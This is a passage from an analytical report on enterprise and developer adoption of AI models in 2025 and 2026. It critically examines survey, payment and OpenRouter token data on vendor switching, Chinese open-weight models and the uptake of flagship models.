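These categories describe the subject of a request, not the industry or size of the company that sent it. The Azure records do include each customer's industry, and the most used model varied substantially between industries, but that shows which model firms preferred, not how soon after its release they switched to it. This evidence doesn't show whether banks upgrade more slowly than software companies, or large firms more slowly than small ones.

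### Six in seven stayed with their vendor

Of the companies Menlo Ventures surveyed for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), 66% said they had upgraded to a newer model from their existing vendor in the past year, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had switched vendor. About six in seven of those that changed models therefore stayed with their vendor.

Even if the 150 respondents were a random sample, the true share of switchers could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%. At the top of that range, upgraders would still outnumber switchers by more than three to one. The main result is therefore fairly safe, and it agrees with the OpenRouter data, which come from a different population. Menlo's statement that vendor switching is "increasingly rare" has less support, because the report gives a rate for only one year.

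Menlo writes that within a month of Claude 4's release, Claude 4 Sonnet had captured 45% of Anthropic users, while the share on Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. These figures need careful interpretation, because a quick reading suggests that two-thirds of Anthropic's customers abandoned Sonnet 3.5 in a month.

That is unlikely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already been on sale for about three months, and on OpenRouter it had replaced much of Sonnet 3.5's use within weeks. If 83% of users were still on Sonnet 3.5 just before Claude 4 arrived, no more than 17% can have been on all of Anthropic's other models together. A month later, 39% were on neither Sonnet 3.5 nor Claude 4 Sonnet. The other models' share would have had to more than double in the very month when customers had a new Sonnet to move to. (This assumes that Menlo assigned each user to one model.)

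Menlo gives no date for the 83%, but a date before the release of Claude 3.7 in February fits the other numbers much better. The fall to 16% would then cover two releases and about four months. The 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet is a better measure of speed, but it is still weak evidence, because Menlo doesn't say how many of its 150 respondents used Anthropic, and it interviewed them at least a month after the release.

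In the same survey, OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 34% in 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, and Anthropic's rose from 24% to 32%, despite the low rate of switching. Google had 20%. As with the 2024 shares, growth in total use could explain much of this change without many customers leaving OpenAI.

Much of the new work was in coding, where Menlo puts Anthropic's market share at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%. If a company keeps its customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o but buys a coding assistant that runs on Claude, it may never report a switch, yet Anthropic's share rises and OpenAI's falls. A low switching rate therefore protects a vendor's existing work much more than its chances of winning new projects.

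Menlo also concludes that companies choose models for performance rather than price, and move "en masse" to the best one. But its own figures show that after the release of Claude 4, 16% of Anthropic's users were still on Sonnet 3.5, a June 2024 model that already had two successors. In the OpenRouter and Azure records, most tokens went to models well below the best available. Some of this disagreement arises because Menlo asked people who build AI applications what they run, while a token count gives great weight to simple, high-volume work such as translation.

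### Using a second model

Companies that keep a second vendor ready can switch quickly, even after years of loyalty to the first. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Because that share counts models rather than vendors, it doesn't show how many customers used more than one vendor. It would include a firm that used GPT-4o for difficult requests and GPT-4o mini for easy ones, even if the firm paid only for OpenAI's models.

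A firm in the middle of an upgrade would also count if it ran the old and new models side by side for a few weeks. As releases become more frequent, more firms will be at that stage in any given month. The rise from 25% to 50% could therefore have happened without any increase in the use of rival vendors.

Most firms that used more than one model concentrated their use heavily on one, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than assigning different models to different tasks. A substantial share, however, gave a second model at least 15% of their tokens. Token share can also understate a second model's importance. If a firm sends 90% of its tokens to a model that costs $1 per million and 10% to one that costs $10 per million, the second model accounts for more than half of the bill.

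Fradkin reports much more mixing of models, but he looked at apps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both Cline and Roo Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and DeepSeek's models were also widely used. Shapes Inc, a chat app, relied mainly on two cheap models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smallest Llama 3.1. An app's total combines the choices of all its users, so a coding tool can show five popular models even if every programmer uses only one. The mix does show that programmers disagreed about which model was best.

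Payment data are more direct evidence of whether businesses use rival vendors. According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), 52% of businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both. These businesses can move work between the two vendors without signing a new contract, so the low switching rate that Menlo measured in 2025 may not last.

### Do the first users stay?

A model that wins customers in its first weeks may still lose them a few months later. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined this in *State of AI* using OpenRouter's request records. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investor a16z, could see when each user sent requests to each model, but not what the requests contained.

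They grouped users into cohorts by the month each user first tried a given model, then calculated the percentage of each cohort that used the model in each later month. If 1,000 people first used a model in June and 350 of them used it in November, the June cohort's retention after five months is 35%. Someone who stops for a month and returns counts as retained again, so a cohort's line on the chart can rise.

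For some models, one early cohort stayed much longer than the later ones. Aubakirova (2025) reports in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* that almost 35% of users who began with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May in their fourth month. People who started in the autumn left much faster. The most extreme case was GPT-4o mini, where the July 2024 cohort stayed and retention was far lower in every later cohort. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal cohort.

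Aubakirova's explanation is that users try one model after another on a problem none has yet solved. When a new model is the first to solve it, they build that model into their product and stop looking. Users who adopt the model later have either already solved their problem with another model or are only experimenting. If this is right, a developer gets one short chance, perhaps lasting until the next big release, to win its most loyal users, and could lose them by releasing late.

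The retention figures are real and useful. The explanation is much less secure, and there are several other ways to get the same curves.

Many people who try a model in its first month are heavy users who follow releases closely, or existing customers of the vendor who upgrade as soon as they can. They might use any good model more regularly than someone who hears of it half a year later. OpenRouter's volume also grew about tenfold in a year, which probably brought in many casual users, who would be more common in the later cohorts.

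Later cohorts also have less time before a better model is released. Users who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June had more than five months before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, while those who started in October had a few weeks. If both groups switched when the new model came out, the October cohort would look less loyal after the same number of months, even though both behaved the same way. The October cohort also has only one later month of data, because the analysis ends on November 30.

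The dates also cast doubt on the Gemini example. Aubakirova calls the June users the launch cohort, but developers could try Gemini 2.5 Pro from late March, and by mid-April it was already the second most popular model in two large coding apps. If OpenRouter listed the preview and final versions as separate models, many "new" users in June had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks. People who had tried the preview and disliked it would already have left, so those who remained would show high retention.

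These models were also not the best on general tests when their loyal cohorts formed. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3 had overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro in April and led when Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, came out while Claude 3.5 Sonnet led. A model can be the first to solve a particular problem without leading an average of 50 benchmarks, but the researchers did not identify any such problems. They inferred from high retention that the model fitted a need, then used that fit to explain the retention.

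Keen early users can't explain everything either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick presumably had some too, and those users didn't stay. Something about the models must also have mattered, whether quality, price or how soon a better alternative arrived. Researchers could use OpenRouter's records to separate the effect of the models from that of the users, by comparing what happened to users who joined in the same month and had similar habits but started on different models.

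Even a clean result would measure loyalty to a model, not to a vendor. A user who sends one request a month also counts the same as a company that runs its whole product on the model. Aubakirova writes that loyal users do a lot of engineering around a model and become hard to win back, but retention rates don't measure how much work users have done or how hard it would be for them to leave.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had substantial use without retaining its users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that none of its user cohorts stayed, but that its total use was about two-thirds that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A few large customers or a steady supply of new ones could explain this. By December 2025, however, the model's share of OpenRouter's tokens was negligible, according to Demirer and colleagues.

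### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

The evidence is thinner for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two most prominent releases of late 2025. Neither is among the six OpenRouter releases that Demirer and colleagues followed in detail, and their Azure records stop in June. The retention study's data end twelve days after Gemini 3 Pro appeared, too soon for even one monthly retention figure.

GPT-5 Pro, the expensive version of GPT-5, led Epoch's index from October 7 to November 18. Customers on OpenRouter paid an average of about $35 per million tokens for it, compared with $2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Aubakirova and colleagues put total use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at roughly 2,800 times that of GPT-5 Pro. Claude had been available for about five times as long, so its use per day was closer to 500 times as high. The researchers note that GPT-5 Pro was still early in its adoption, but its use was similar to that of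 the original GPT-4, which cost about the same and was more than two years old. They describe both as models customers reserve for their most demanding tasks.

This shows that a developer can hold the benchmark record for six weeks with a model that hardly anyone on OpenRouter uses. It is weak evidence about use of the ordinary GPT-5, which many more customers could afford, and no evidence about people who bought GPT-5 Pro directly from OpenAI.

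## 2025 and 2026: Chinese models rise fast among developers and slowly in business spending

Claude's users mostly stayed with Claude in 2025, even when Google offered a cheaper model with a higher coding score. Chinese models are cheaper still. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) and charge far less than competitors abroad, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Among developers using OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to about two-thirds in November 2026. But in September 2026, Chinese models accounted for less than 4% of American companies' spending on models.

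### DeepSeek replaces Llama, then loses ground

DeepSeek released its V3 model at the end of December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the effect in monthly OpenRouter figures. DeepSeek's share of tokens peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026. The share of Llama, Meta's American open-weight family, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, even though Meta released Llama 4 in April.

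These shares cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month, because OpenRouter gave the researchers data on no others. They exclude closed models such as Claude, and "zero" means that no Llama model made the top ten. People were still using Llama in February 2026, when it was the base for 11% of the new modified models that users uploaded to Hugging Face, the main site for published weights.

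DeepSeek's share of all tokens was much smaller. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models from all countries handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and 31.1% of a third is roughly 10%. But OpenRouter was growing so fast that DeepSeek probably processed more tokens in January 2026 than at its June peak, if open-weight models kept their share of the total.

Newer Chinese models took much of the share that DeepSeek lost. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the top-ten tokens by January. MiniMax went from nothing to substantial traffic in one quarter. Tunguz describes the lead among open-weight models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi around the turn of the year, followed by launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Tencent.

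Some figures for 2026 include closed models. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), an unofficial estimate, put Xiaomi at 13.0% of all tokens in the four weeks to mid-April. Of the four cases in the table, only the bottom two include closed models, as the last column shows.

| Model family | Before release | High | Later | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | At most 2.8% (Nov 2024) | 75.6% (Jun 2025) | 31.1% (Jan 2026) | Top ten open-weight models |
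| Llama 4 | 37.4% for older Llamas (Jan 2025) | – | 0% (Aug 2025) | Top ten open-weight models |
| Xiaomi MiMo | About 0% (Nov 2025) | 13.0% (Mar–Apr 2026) | 6.7%, leading model only (Oct 2026) | All tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 24% (early Oct 2026) | 5% (late Nov 2026) | All tokens |

Aubakirova and colleagues note that use of new open-weight models stayed high after the release weeks, and infer that developers were running them in real products rather than just trying them out. The inference is reasonable, but these shares mostly lasted months rather than years.

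Tokens are a better measure of business use than downloads, and the two measures rank Qwen and DeepSeek differently. Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as the next eight developers' models combined. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek processed 14.37 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, while Qwen processed 5.59 trillion. Small models account for most of Qwen's downloads, many of which come from automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year also adds only one download to the count.

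### How large is the lead on OpenRouter?

Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of all OpenRouter tokens in the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. In February 2026 their share was 6% to 13%, according to CNBC figures cited in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By mid-July the five most used models were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

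Most of this rise came from new use rather than from replacing other models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March, while Chinese models went from a small fraction of it to more than half. If Chinese models started at 13% and ended at just over half, use of all other models still rose by more than half. American vendors won a smaller part of the new work, but their total token volume didn't fall.

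*中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news service 經濟通, gives the most lopsided figures. In the week of November 23 to 29, Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion of 252 trillion tokens and American models processed 13.94 trillion, a ratio of 11.9 to one.

That ratio is badly misleading, because both totals include only the nine most used models. According to the figures in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, the American total covers only two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with 7.39 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 with 6.55 trillion. Another 72 trillion tokens, 29% of the week's total, went to models further down the list. Even if all of those models were American, Chinese models would have had nearly twice as many tokens as American ones. Chinese models clearly led, but these figures don't show whether the lead was twofold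 or tenfold.

The same problem affects the weekly changes. The American total supposedly fell 27% that week, but some of the fall came from one American model dropping off the list. Three had been in the top nine a week earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

Chinese models' lead is much smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. From October 5 to 11, they received about 48% of requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Among the top nine models that week, Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion tokens and American ones for 18.97 trillion. The token totals leave out models below the top nine, but the difference probably also reflects the length of requests, since one request may contain a sentence and another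 thousands of lines of code. Agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, now generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' latest yearly report, *2026* (2026). A few busy agents can therefore shift token shares more than thousands of people typing questions.

The fastest rise was also partly an upgrade from an older model. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, an improved version of V4.1 Flash, on October 17. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the new model ranked first in the week to October 25, with 33.6 trillion tokens. By late November it had 100 trillion, about 40% of OpenRouter's total. V4.1 Flash fell from 41 trillion tokens in early October to 13.5 trillion in late November, so up to 27.5 trillion may have moved to the new model, much as work moved between Claude models in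 2025. The rest of the new model's use was either new work or work that came from other vendors.

Developers also don't simply choose the strongest open-weight model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 above the new DeepSeek, but no Kimi model was among the six most used on OpenRouter in late November.

### What American businesses pay for

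In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, DeepSeek had 1% of enterprise workloads, six months after R1 made it famous. The combined share of open-weight models had fallen from 19% to 13%. One respondent started trials with Llama and DeepSeek but ended up running everything on closed models because the others couldn't keep up. By December the open-weight share was 11%, and Chinese open-weight models had 1% of enterprise API use, according to stateofai.pages.dev's *Executive Summary*, a second-hand account of Menlo's next report.

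The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between September 8 and 26, 2026. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese business newspaper article by 岳 (2026), Menlo estimates that open-weight models now handle 19% of enterprise tokens, up from 11%, but that their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Chinese models account for 89% of the open-weight spending, which works out to about 3.6% of what American enterprises spend on models.

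The shares of tokens and spending moved in opposite directions because open-weight prices fell so fast. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the same report, puts the average price of a million tokens at about $0.13 on an open-weight model and $0.70 on a closed one. At those prices, 19% of tokens accounts for about 4% of spending, so Menlo's figures are at least consistent with each other. Open-weight token use grew 22.5-fold in a year while the price fell by a factor of 3.3, which implies that spending on these models rose almost sevenfold from a small base.

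Kimi has 61% of open-weight spending, compared with 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Z.ai's GLM, 7% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. DeepSeek, however, is far ahead on OpenRouter. The spending shares may be unreliable, because only some of the 400 respondents can have used open-weight models, and a few large customers could account for much of Kimi's share. If they are roughly right, American companies took up Kimi within months. Chinese models together had only 1% of enterprise use in Menlo's previous report.

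观察者网's headline, which translates roughly as "89% paid to Chinese AI", is wrong about who gets paid. An American company that runs Kimi through an American host such as Fireworks pays Fireworks. That counts as spending on a Chinese model, but the money need not go to China.

Ramp's payment records show a slower rise in a different measure, the number of businesses that pay for model-serving platforms. These platforms host hundreds of models, including most open-weight ones.

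| Month in 2026 | Share of AI-buying businesses that paid for a model-serving platform |
|---|---|
| January | 4.5% |
| June | 5.8% |
| July | 6.1% |
| August | 6.4% |

The July figure appears in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Among all businesses in Ramp's data, including those that don't buy AI, the August rate was 3.6%. Ramp thinks the true rate for open-weight models is probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed ones. But the true rate could also be higher than 6.4%, because that figure leaves out companies that run the weights on their own machines, and probably some that use them through an ordinary cloud account.

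Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of platform customers also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both in June. Only about 0.2% of AI-buying businesses used a platform and paid neither vendor. The median platform customer spent $248 per employee on AI that month, 21% more than in May and about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Ramp concludes that cheap models let these firms do more with AI instead of spending less.

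This is good evidence that few firms have left the American vendors completely, but weaker evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic lost no work, since a firm that keeps a single subscription still counts as a customer.

### Where the gap comes from

In September 2026, Chinese models had at least 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, based on weekly figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They had at most about 19% of American enterprises' tokens, unless companies also used many closed Chinese models, and about 3.6% of those enterprises' spending. Price explains most of the difference between the two enterprise shares. It has a similar effect on OpenRouter. In Codesota's April estimate, Qwen had 12.7% of tokens and 4.6% of dollars there, while Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of dollars.

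The difference between 48% and 19% has more to do with who the customers are. OpenRouter serves mainly app developers, and more than half of its use in 2025 came from accounts outside the United States. Menlo's latest survey and Ramp both cover American businesses.

Developers can also try these models almost immediately. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that leading Chinese models now come with licences that put almost no limits on commercial use. More than 40 providers sell DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 through OpenRouter and compete on price, and a developer with an OpenRouter account can test the model without a new contract.

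Large companies have more to settle before they adopt a model. Menlo said in mid-2025 that open-weight models had a low share because they were nine to twelve months behind closed ones in performance, they were technically difficult to deploy, and enterprises were reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs. The summary of Menlo's December report puts more weight on support, proof of compliance and running costs. Using an American host removes much of the worry about sending data to a Chinese company, though a security team may still want to examine the model itself. Such reviews could plausibly delay large firms by months, but token counts and payment records don't measure how long they take.

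### Chinese models under other names

Some businesses use Chinese models without buying them. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models in their services, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). A company whose programmers use Composer 2 pays Cursor, so payment records don't show it as a customer for Chinese models. Ramp's rate therefore understates how many businesses depend on these models, although it may also overstate use by counting platforms that sell closed models too.

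The total effect is hard to estimate. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers further trained a model for their own purposes in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those who did relied on outside partners. That is a small group, but one product can have many business customers. When a company such as Cursor changes its default from Claude to its own version of Kimi, customers who keep the default switch too, and Anthropic may lose work from companies that never compared the two models.

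### Use inside China

Much less is known about companies in China. 經濟通's *大摩：中國AI邁向商業化，企業軟件及AI代理料成下一階段受益者* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley survey from the second half of 2026 in which 37% of Chinese technology chiefs said their company had launched its first AI or language-model project, up from 27% in the first half. DeepSeek was doing well among enterprises. Morgan Stanley's analysts think the main obstacles are security, reliability, cost and data that isn't ready for use, rather than a lack of demand or capable models. Some of these resemble the obstacles Menlo describes in the United States, even though a Chinese company buying DeepSeek doesn't have to worry about a foreign supplier.

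The companies surveyed preferred privately run models and models specialised for their field. OpenRouter's data does not include private use, and Hugging Face's counts exclude downloads from other sites such as ModelScope. The survey measures how many companies have started using AI, not how soon they replace one model with the next.

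## 2026: Anthropic passes OpenAI, and the most expensive models spread slowly

American businesses spent little on Chinese models in 2026, but the balance between their two main American vendors changed quickly. In January, almost twice as many businesses in Ramp's payment data paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic. By October, more paid Anthropic than OpenAI. Yet Claude Fable 5, the model that gave Anthropic the benchmark record in June, made up only a small part of Anthropic's sales.

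### Ten months of payments

The table shows the share of businesses that paid each vendor, as Ramp first published it. The February figures come from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* and the March and April figures from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Where Ramp gave only a monthly change, the rate is calculated from that change. The last column lists new records on Epoch's index, from an edition that ends on September 1.

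| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | New benchmark record |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | – |
| February | 24.4% | 34.4% | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| April, new method | 38.5% | 39.6% | |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | – |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Claude Fable 5 |
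| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | – |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | – |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | not covered |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | not covered |

Ramp's change of method moves the month when Anthropic passed OpenAI from April to May, and it also changes how OpenAI seems to have fared. On the old method, OpenAI lost about one in eight of its customers between December and April. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* originally put the October 2025 shares at 35.8% for OpenAI and 14.3% for Anthropic, but Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives revised figures of 40.6% and 16.6%. On the revised figures, OpenAI had the same share of businesses in October 2026 as a year earlier, while Anthropic's share nearly tripled.

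The difference may be because some companies had switched from subscriptions on a company card to larger contracts that the old method missed, so they looked like customers who had left.

The October rates were the latest as of December 1. They include a third vendor, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month.

### Releases explain little of the rise

Anthropic gained most in February, March and April, when its rate rose by 4.9, 6.2 and 3.8 points. OpenAI held Epoch's benchmark record throughout. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February may have helped, but its best month was March, when OpenAI extended its record with GPT-5.4 Pro. After Anthropic took the record in June, its growth slowed to about a point a month, then to a third of a point in August.

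That slowdown came when more than half of the businesses already paid for AI and fewer new ones were starting, so it doesn't mean Fable 5 put customers off. But if benchmark records brought in customers, the slow months should have come before the fast ones.

First-time buyers also shifted away from OpenAI while it was ahead on tests. According to *The Great AI Switching*, an unofficial dashboard built on Ramp's card data, OpenAI's share of new buyers dropped from 77% to 68% in September 2025, when GPT-5 led Epoch's index. By February 2026 it was 32%, and Anthropic's was 65%. Ramp itself estimates that Anthropic won about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two that month.

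Anthropic's products explain more of its rise. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* credits Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and Cowork, an easier product for people who don't program. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, judged OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, roughly comparable, cheaper, and arguably better on some benchmarks. Anthropic still had more demand than it could serve and was limiting customers' usage. Kharazian wondered whether Claude had become fashionable, especially after a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. His examples were a pop star and a senator, who are weak evidence of how companies buy software.

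SpaceXAI's jump in October also followed the launch of a product. Grok Bot, released in August, gives each customer AI "teammates" that run on their own cloud computers. But Grok models had only 2.2% of token spending in Ramp's sample in the week to October 23, so a popular product can add customers long before those customers move much of their work to it from other vendors.

Models and products are hard to separate completely, because a coding agent's quality depends on the model inside it, and that model may be better at programming than its overall rank suggests. Executives at large companies gave the models much of the credit.

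### What large companies were running in January

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the results of a16z's third annual survey, which covered 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of those surveyed, 78% had OpenAI models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. Among Anthropic's customers, 75% were running its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, compared with 46% of OpenAI's customers running GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro.

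The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the percentages are based on about 44 and 78 companies. But it doesn't show that the company's customers upgrade faster, because Anthropic's models had been out longer. Sonnet 4.5 had been available since the autumn and Opus 4.5 since November. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, only seven weeks before a16z published the results, and 46% adoption in that time is quick for very large companies.

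A company can also count as having a model "in production" while barely using it, as a bank would if it used GPT-5.2 in one internal tool and GPT-4o in twenty. OpenAI had won many of these customers earlier, and Wang and colleagues found that these customers often kept older models because those still worked well enough. Companies that bought Claude for programming had more reason to want each improvement.

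a16z invests in OpenAI, which it discloses, and the survey firm did not choose respondents at random. The results on Anthropic run against a16z's interest, so they are probably not a product of it. YipitData, which tracks spending for investors, found similar rates in a panel of about 1,000 companies: around 85% for OpenAI and 55% for Anthropic. Ramp's rates for the same winter are much lower for both vendors because its sample includes many small businesses that buy no AI.

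### Adding a vendor or leaving one

Menlo's 2025 survey found that 11% of companies had switched vendors in a year. That seems to conflict with Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which states that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched from another GenAI vendor".

Ramp found that 52% of businesses using either vendor used both, which casts doubt on the word "switched". Combining that figure with the adoption rates under the old method gives an estimate of how many businesses paid only Anthropic and how many paid only OpenAI. The January column uses Ramp's finding that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

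| Share of all businesses | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Both | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| Anthropic only | 4.1% | 11.6% |

In April, about 66% of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI. If 43% had left OpenAI for Anthropic, that figure could be no higher than 57%. Many of the 43% must therefore have kept their earlier vendor, unless many came from vendors other than OpenAI. The unofficial dashboard defines a similar measure as customers "who were using another AI provider first", which would include a company that added Claude without cancelling anything.

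The two switching figures also have different bases, and the findings are compatible. Menlo's 11% is a share of all the companies it surveyed, over one year. Ramp's 43% is a share of one fast-growing vendor's customers, with no stated time limit. That group is about 29% of all the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, and many in it had kept their first vendor.

Some businesses left OpenAI. In the table, the share of businesses paying only Anthropic grew by 7.5 points in three months, while the share paying for any AI grew by only 3.8 points. These figures probably overstate how many left, because the old method missed many of OpenAI's enterprise customers.

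Ramp had earlier dismissed switching because about 4% of each vendor's customers cancelled each month, but equal cancellation rates don't rule it out. Four percent of OpenAI's customers was about 1.5% of all businesses, which would account for half of Anthropic's gain in January if they had all moved to Anthropic. The overlap between the two customer lists is much better evidence that most businesses were adding a vendor.

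Paying a second vendor is easier than moving a working application to its model. *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*, Playtech's Romanian summary of an October 2026 survey by the technology site VentureBeat, reports that 47% of respondents' organisations had replaced the model inside a production system in the past year. Of those organisations, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra technical work, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the application performed worse, needed partial rebuilding, or went back to the old model. These replacements include upgrades within one vendor, so the survey can't show how much harder it is to change vendors.

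Contracts seem to be a smaller obstacle. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian writes that, from what businesses have told him, customers have the stronger negotiating position and the contracts aren't particularly restrictive.

### Fable 5 after one month

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it three days later under US export controls, and brought it back on July 1, according to *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). Ramp measured Fable 5's uptake over roughly its first month back on sale and compared it with that of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9.

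| Share within its own vendor | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 23% |

In July, Fable 5 brought in about three-quarters as much money as Sol. Ramp's token sample leans technical, so Ramp thinks uptake among ordinary businesses was even lower.

Fable 5's tokens cost about twice as much as the other tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol's cost about 10% less than the other tokens they bought from OpenAI. A lower price is unusual for a flagship, but The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92% with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic customers who wanted the newest model had to pay much more per token, while many OpenAI customers could probably upgrade without paying more.

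On list prices, Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol. The difference in what customers paid may have been larger. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, gives price changes that imply averages of about $1.15 per million tokens for Anthropic and $0.77 for OpenAI at the start of August. Combined with the shares in the table, these put Fable 5 at roughly $2.20 per million tokens and Sol at $0.70, a ratio of three to one. (Average prices are far below list prices partly because vendors give large discounts on text that a model has already processed.)

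*Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026) reported on August 25 that Fable 5's share of Anthropic spending had stalled at 11%. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a second-hand account of a Financial Times story, said the model was spreading more slowly than Anthropic's earlier flagships.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, gives a more favourable reading in the same account. He argues that Anthropic cares about its total sales and that Fable 5 complements its other models. The 11% share doesn't show whether he is right. Even 11% was a real gain if customers bought Fable 5 for difficult work on top of everything they already ran on Opus, but if they moved work from Opus to Fable 5, Anthropic would have earned part of that money anyway.

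### Opus 5 at half the price

On July 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same price as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic's system card says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, although by Buntz's count it scored higher on eight of 13 benchmarks.

*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's July figures for each Anthropic model. They add up to 63%, so they are probably shares of spending on all vendors' models.

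| Anthropic model | Share of July spending |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% |
| Three older 4.5 models | 3.0% |

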